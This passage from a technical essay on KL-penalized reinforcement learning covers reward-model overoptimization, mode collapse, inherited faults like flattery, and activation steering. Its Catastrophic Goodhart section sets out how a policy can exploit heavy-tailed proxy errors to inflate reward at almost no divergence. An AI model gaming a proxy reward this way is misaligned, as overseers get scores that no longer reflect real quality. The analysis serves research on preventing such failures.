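gain from picking the best of n answers = d (a − b d)

The second curve peaks at *d* = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since *d* is the square root of the divergence, the best stopping point is a quarter of the divergence that would erase the gain. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It only kept the policy from moving as far, much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* selection to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

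Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the first formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. A user with few comparisons therefore needs a tighter limit than one with many.

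These are averages over ordinary errors, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a proxy that is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. It models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*.

Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³ under the reference policy. An agent that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 to one in 1,000 increases its average proxy reward by at least about 1, with a divergence of 0.013 nats. If it instead raises the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000, it gains at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By continuing this way, the agent can increase its reward without limit while diverging less and less. If the chance of an error above *t* were exp(−*t*) instead,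 the same two changes would require divergences of about 1 and 10 nats.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, but training with an ordinary penalty may not find them. If true utility is not heavy-tailed, their utility becomes no better than the reference policy's as their divergence from it approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues think the failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, because the agent can then raise its score by making its errors more extreme and giving up real quality to stay within the limit.

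Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if error and utility are independent and both have light tails, utility has no upper limit, and the proxy reward varies continuously. In practice, error and utility are probably not independent. That could explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, even though Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the reward models they tested.

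"Catastrophic Goodhart" draws its best evidence from 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, whose scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normally distributed. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and add over 13 nats of KL divergence. A more thorough search might find worse errors.

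Bounding the reward prevents this failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can gain at most 0.1 in expected reward. But a bound can introduce other errors, since a trading program whose reward stops falling after a certain loss gets no extra penalty for a larger one.

### Does the penalty reduce variety by design?

Models trained by reinforcement learning often give one kind of good answer over and over, which researchers call mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because the best policy under the usual objective isn't diverse. They reject the common explanation, found in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) among others, that minimizing KL(new ‖ reference) leads a policy to settle on one peak of a distribution and ignore the rest. A flexible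 enough model can match several peaks with either direction of KL.

Their argument follows from the exponential solution. For two answers y₁ and y₂,

log [ π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ] = log [ π(y₁)/π(y₂) ] + [ r_R(y₁) − r_R(y₂) ]/β

If the reference policy gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy at every β, so a rare correct answer remains less likely than a common one. If the rarer answer has the higher reward, exactly one value of β makes the two equally likely. That value is 0.13 in one of the paper's examples, and the rarer answer is the more likely one only when β is below it.

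The first case is a problem for anyone who uses a weak penalty with a finely graded reward. Whether the second is a failure depends on the goal. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse if it gives *all* high-reward answers a high probability. A policy that keeps a 15-to-1 ratio between two correct answers is not diverse by this definition, but it is what a user who wants to preserve an agent's habits would ask for.

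*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives every action some probability if the reference does. This is compatible with the previous result, despite sounding like the opposite, because even a probability as small as 10⁻⁴³ is above zero.

GX-Chen and colleagues also found losses that the objective doesn't explain. They rewarded the language model Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". Across a range of penalty weights, all but one run with the usual objective produced a model that gave only one answer, usually "1", which it had favored from the start. The best policy under that objective would have kept the original ratio. Any run that settled on "2" must therefore have missed that policy, as must any that settled on "1", unless the model had almost never answered "2" before training.

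Training can destroy variety that the objective would keep. This didn't happen in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' 100-action problem, but when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a KL penalty to find paths through a graph, its answers used relatively few of the possible routes. Adding a reward for taking different routes helped considerably.

*ARMOR* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that continues from the best policy found so far and uses that policy as the reference. Penalties of the usual strength didn't stop performance from declining. KL(reference ‖ new) also rose much more than KL(new ‖ reference), which suggests that the model had abandoned some of its ways of reasoning.

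GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the rewards. For every answer above a quality threshold, they replace the reward with

r̄(y) = r_R(z) + β [ log π(z) − log π(y) ]

where *z* is the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. The correction cancels the reference's preferences, so all good answers become equally likely. In the test with "1" and "2", many runs then gave both answers about equally often. In a creative-writing test, the method beat standard training on most measures of variety, though the answers were still closer in meaning to one another than the original model's. For policy customization the remedy is often unsuitable, because it deliberately erases the old proportions among good answers.

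A model can become less random overall without losing variety among its correct answers. Suppose it gives each of ten correct answers with probability 0.01 and is wrong the rest of the time. If training raises each probability to 0.1, the model becomes much less random and its divergence from the reference is 2.3 nats, but the ten answers remain equally likely. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore penalizes only changes in the proportions among correct answers. In its mathematics tests, this gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

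On this evidence, "by design" is too strong a claim about KL penalties in general. It fits weak penalties with unequal rewards and rare answers that the user wanted to make common. The version published in 2026 has a narrower title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

### Faults that fidelity preserves

Staying close to the reference model preserves an agent's bad habits as well as its good ones. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 60 percent of its answers, and its owner trains it to be brief. If flattering and frank answers earn the same reward for brevity, the best policy still flatters 60 percent of the time. Cutting that to 1 percent would take a separate penalty of 5β for flattery, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. It would also move the model 0.86 nats from the reference, and the KL penalty discourages that move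 just as it would discourage the loss of a useful skill.

Gaps in the model's abilities persist for the same reason. *SAGE* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty neglects correct answers that the reference model rarely gives, even though they earn full reward and may use a different way of reasoning.

Even a fault that the new reward penalizes can persist at a low rate. A model learns from the answers it produces, so once it rarely gives bad answers, training has few to correct. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having a small language model complete the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, which let them calculate the probability of an offensive completion exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then barely at all.

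RePULSe addresses this by training a second model to find bad answers that the first might still give, then making those answers less likely. In the same test, it reached a much lower probability of offensive completions with nearly the same average reward. Lowering that probability matters for a widely used chatbot because, over billions of queries, a fault that appears once in a million answers can still affect thousands of people.

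### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it helps | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better reference policy | Poor or overconfident probabilities; unfamiliar states; inherited faults | Better training data, or an imitator that knows when it is unsure | Errors in the new reward |
| Old requirements in the new reward | Damage that costs little divergence; faults the user can name | A score for each requirement | Qualities nobody listed; scores the agent can exploit |
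| Hard constraints | Outcomes that must never occur | A reliable way to recognize them in advance | Everything the constraint doesn't cover |
| Direct tests of old abilities | Any loss that shows up in the test | The old tasks and enough trials | Rare failures; abilities nobody tested |

A better reference improves the fidelity term itself, so it helps even with qualities that nobody can write down. It is often the hardest remedy to obtain because the user may have only the finished policy.

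Adding an old requirement to the reward can have a large effect. Suppose a harmful shortcut has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and earns 1 more unit of add-on reward than other actions. At β = 0.1, the best policy takes the shortcut 96 percent of the time. If the user adds a penalty of 2 for taking the shortcut, its probability drops to about one in 22 million. Li and colleagues' suggestion to include collision avoidance when customizing a driving policy is a remedy of this kind.

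A hard constraint rules out the forbidden action whatever the reward, but it has to restrict the right thing. Cohen and colleagues strictly limited divergence, and the teacher still fell silent. A constraint can also take effect too late. For example, a rule against steering off the road fails if the car is already going too fast for any permitted action to keep it on the road.

Direct tests can reveal damage even when nobody knows its cause, though they don't prevent it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why the usual training charts may miss it. During mode collapse, the reward rises, the KL divergence levels off, and each answer looks good by itself, so you have to compare many answers to see that they have become alike. Average randomness per token is a poor substitute for this comparison. On science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that a model taught by a copy of itself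 was *more* random per token than one trained by reinforcement learning, yet solved fewer questions when allowed 16 attempts.

If a modified agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the user can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing at that confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A method like RePULSe, which searches for bad outputs, can find some of these rare failures much sooner, but an unsuccessful search gives no comparable guarantee.

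## Can looking inside the network confine a change to the intended behavior?

Engineers could try to find the part of a network that produces an unwanted behavior and change only that part, rather than just testing for damage afterward. This can work only if the part accounts for most of the behavior and for little else.

Researchers usually look for such parts in the activations, the numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes on. Unlike weights, activations depend on what the agent currently sees or reads. People can edit activations while the agent runs without changing any weights, and can switch the edit off at any time, but they need access to the network's internals.

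### A maze agent with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The agent had evidently learned two goals that led to the same place during training.

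About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the replacement would affect the agent only when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze.

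The test used 200 mazes and measured the agent's most likely action at the square where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. That action changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 percent when they matched. So the channels mainly track the cheese, but they also carry other information that affects the route.

Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

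Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese:

v = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

new activations = old activations + αv

Subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it (α = +1) had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Reversing the sign of α therefore doesn't reliably reverse the effect.

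The study has no separate test of side effects, but we can check whether an agent without the cheese vector behaves as if there were no cheese. In some mazes it did, and in a few it took different actions. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The edit seems to hide cheese at one location, which is a much narrower change than removing the tendency to seek it.

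This was early work on one small network in a simple environment. More recent studies of language models measure side effects much more thoroughly.

### Steering strength as a trade-off weight

For a language model, a developer can collect texts that show a behavior and texts that don't, average the activations *h* at one layer for each group, and subtract. Activation steering adds the result to the model's activations as it writes:

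v = average h with the behavior − average h without it

h′ = h + αv

The steering strength α is another weight between new preferences and old behavior. Its role is clearest if the developer steers just before the last step, where the model calculates a score w_a · h for each possible token *a* and turns the scores into probabilities. Steering raises each score by α w_a · v, so

π̂(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( α w_a · v )

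This is the exponential solution for a KL penalty, with w_a · v as the add-on reward and α as 1/β. Many models rescale their activations before the last step, so for them the match is approximate. The formula may also explain why steering has side effects. The implied reward for a token is the same in every context, so a vector for formal language gives each word the same reward in a computer program as in a business letter.

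Developers usually steer at a middle layer. The later layers can then adapt the effect to the context, but no simple formula predicts the resulting probabilities.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 separately for use of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that ignored the instruction scored zero even if it mentioned the bridge often.

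Prompting averaged 0.89 and fine-tuning with LoRA 0.62. Steering with a difference of averages, as in the formula above, averaged only 0.24, while steering with a vector trained directly on examples averaged 0.54. Increasing the strength of any steering method made the answers less relevant.

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, scored 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders perform nearly as well as LoRA when labeled examples guide the choice of features. That would still leave them well behind prompting.

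In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety. The table gives some of their results for the smaller model, on the same scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained steering method that adjusts its strength at each token. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

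| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, because an answer about taxes becomes less relevant when it has to mention a bridge. But the size of the loss varied by method. For each point gained on the concept, prompting lost 0.12 points of relevance, A-PSR lost 0.37, and the difference of averages lost 0.84.

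On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had more side effects overall. This comparison gives equal weight to 11 measures of side effects, and the ranking of methods changes from one measure to another. A-PSR made the concept more prominent than prompting did, which some users may consider worth the additional side effects.

### Which other behaviors change?

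In tests by Yang and colleagues, weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. This suggests that the vectors affect other behaviors as well as the intended one, beyond any general disruption they cause.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) mapped these connections for 67 behaviors in three models. Steering one behavior significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors changed scores by less than 0.01. About 64 percent of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make the model either more elaborate or more terse, in addition to its other effects.

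The similarity between two behaviors' vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in how steering toward one affected the other. Similarity is the same whichever behavior is steered, but the side effects often differ. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that uses unsteered text to estimate how a change at one layer affects a later one. For the side effects it flagged as large, the method correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

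### Steering within a budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, limits how much performance a model may lose on three tests of knowledge and common sense, then looks for the strongest steering within that limit. Raj steers seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal, both up and down in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and then checks each chosen setting on new questions.

| Allowed loss (percentage points) | Settings with any steering, out of 56 | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
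|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 | 56 | 43 |

The strictest limit may reject some harmless settings because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes 5 percent of 1,500 answers, improving half of them and worsening the other half. The true loss is zero, but the lower end of a 95 percent interval is about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting fails.

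The three-point limit did not protect abilities outside the three tests. At that limit, school mathematics scores fell by an average of 10 points, although each test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings.

Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the steering settings, but some of them had different effects on free-form answers. Steering toward hallucination and away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering for and against flattery worked as intended.

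### The smallest change that reaches a chosen return

Another way to find out what an agent's performance depends on is to look for the smallest change in its policy that would make it better or worse. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, write this as

minimize | J(π̂) − R_target | + k KL(π ‖ π̂)

where J is the average return on the basic task, R_target is the return someone wants to ask about, and *k* weights the divergence from the original policy. The method requires the basic reward.

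Suppose the basic rewards for the three actions that the earlier agent chooses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0, 1 and 2. Its average reward is 0.4. The closest policy with an average of 1 has probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, at a divergence of 0.25 nats, because the agent needs to replace some of its first actions with third ones but can keep choosing the second as often as before. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also give an average of 1, but with a divergence of 0.59 nats.

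If *k* is above about 1.3 in this example, the penalty keeps the policy from reaching the target. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this by regularly replacing the original policy in the penalty with the latest one. As in Zhang's method for language models, the penalty then limits each step but not the total distance, so the result may not be the smallest change. With very small steps, the example policy would instead end at probabilities of about 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36, which is 0.27 nats from the original. That is nearly as close, but the explanation differs because the second action's probability now changes too.

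In simulated control tasks, the method came close to its target scores. Starting from an agent that balanced a pole with the maximum score of 500, it produced agents that averaged 56, 246 and 452 for targets of 50, 250 and 450. In another task, a spacecraft fell quickly halfway through its descent and landed near the right-hand flag. It improved by descending more evenly and landing further left. A two-legged robot that half knelt on its right leg walked more upright when given a higher target and knelt more when given a lower one. People had to compare the agents' movements to find these explanations for the changes in score. The main results also don't include how far each new policy was from the original.

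The same optimization can also modify an agent. If the target is the highest possible return, the first term is the shortfall from that maximum. Minimizing the whole expression then means maximizing J − k KL(π ‖ π̂), which is ordinary training with a KL penalty. A user can study the difference between the two policies to get an explanation, or keep the new policy to get a better agent.

*BXRL* (2026) applies the idea to a specific behavior instead of the return. In its example, reducing a driving agent's collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1 requires slowing down more often when the car ahead is close, with almost no change elsewhere. This is nearly a policy customization problem, except that it sets a target level instead of a weight for the new requirement. But several policies may be equally close to the original, and different starting points can lead to different ones, so a single run may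 give only one of several possible explanations.

### Policies that people can read and edit

A more drastic option is to replace the network with a readable model such as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests like "Is the car within half a meter of the grass?" If the user changes that limit to one meter, the tree's action can change only when the car is between half a meter and one meter from the grass. Steering vectors provide no such guarantee. However, the edited agent may still end up in new states where the unchanged rules work badly.

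*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to make such a tree from a trained policy. The method fits a tree to the network's actions, lets the tree control the agent, and records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. After several rounds, it converts the best-performing tree into a program. If the network's Q-function is available and the agent picks from a list of actions, the method gives more weight to states where a bad choice would greatly reduce expected reward.

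Translating the network into a tree can reduce performance before the user makes any edits. A tree that agrees with the network on 99 percent of decisions still disagrees nine times in a lap of 900 decisions, and one of those could be at a hairpin. A larger tree can copy the network more closely but is harder to read. A tree that outputs only one action per state also discards the network's probabilities, which Residual Q-Learning needs. The user should therefore compare the edited tree with both the original network and the unedited tree.

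Concept-based agents are a compromise in which a network first estimates named quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a simpler rule uses them to choose an action. The user can edit the rule, but the agent may lose any skill that depends on something outside the list of concepts. It is unclear how much skill an agent as complex as GT Sophy would lose under either approach, since success in a small game is weak evidence about high-speed racing.

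### Does inspection reveal changes that output distances miss?

An average distance between outputs can hide an important change. In a separate test on 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the cheese-tracking activations and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square. The average change was 1.26 percent when the cheese locations could differ and 0.88 percent when they matched. The gap was small, but the same kind of replacement often changed the agent's choice at the squares where the two paths separate. Measuring outputs at those squares was enough to reveal the effect. The agent's two goals also first appeared in its behavior in unfamiliar mazes, and inspecting the network then helped explain them.

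Raj's experiments with random vectors support the same conclusion. Raj scaled the random vectors until they caused the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the real steering vectors. The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points on average, and the random ones barely moved it. Divergence on unrelated prompts is therefore weak evidence of which behavior has changed, but researchers can detect the difference by testing on relevant prompts, without looking inside the network.

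The best evidence that inspection adds something is the single counterexample from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, where preserved internal components were a better guide to retained ability than KL divergence. In *RL's Razor*, general measures of change in activations did worse than KL divergence. Inspection may therefore be useful mainly when researchers already know which components matter for the old skill. In a convincing test, researchers would inspect modified agents whose behavior looks equally good, predict which will fail in new situations, and then run the agents in those situations.
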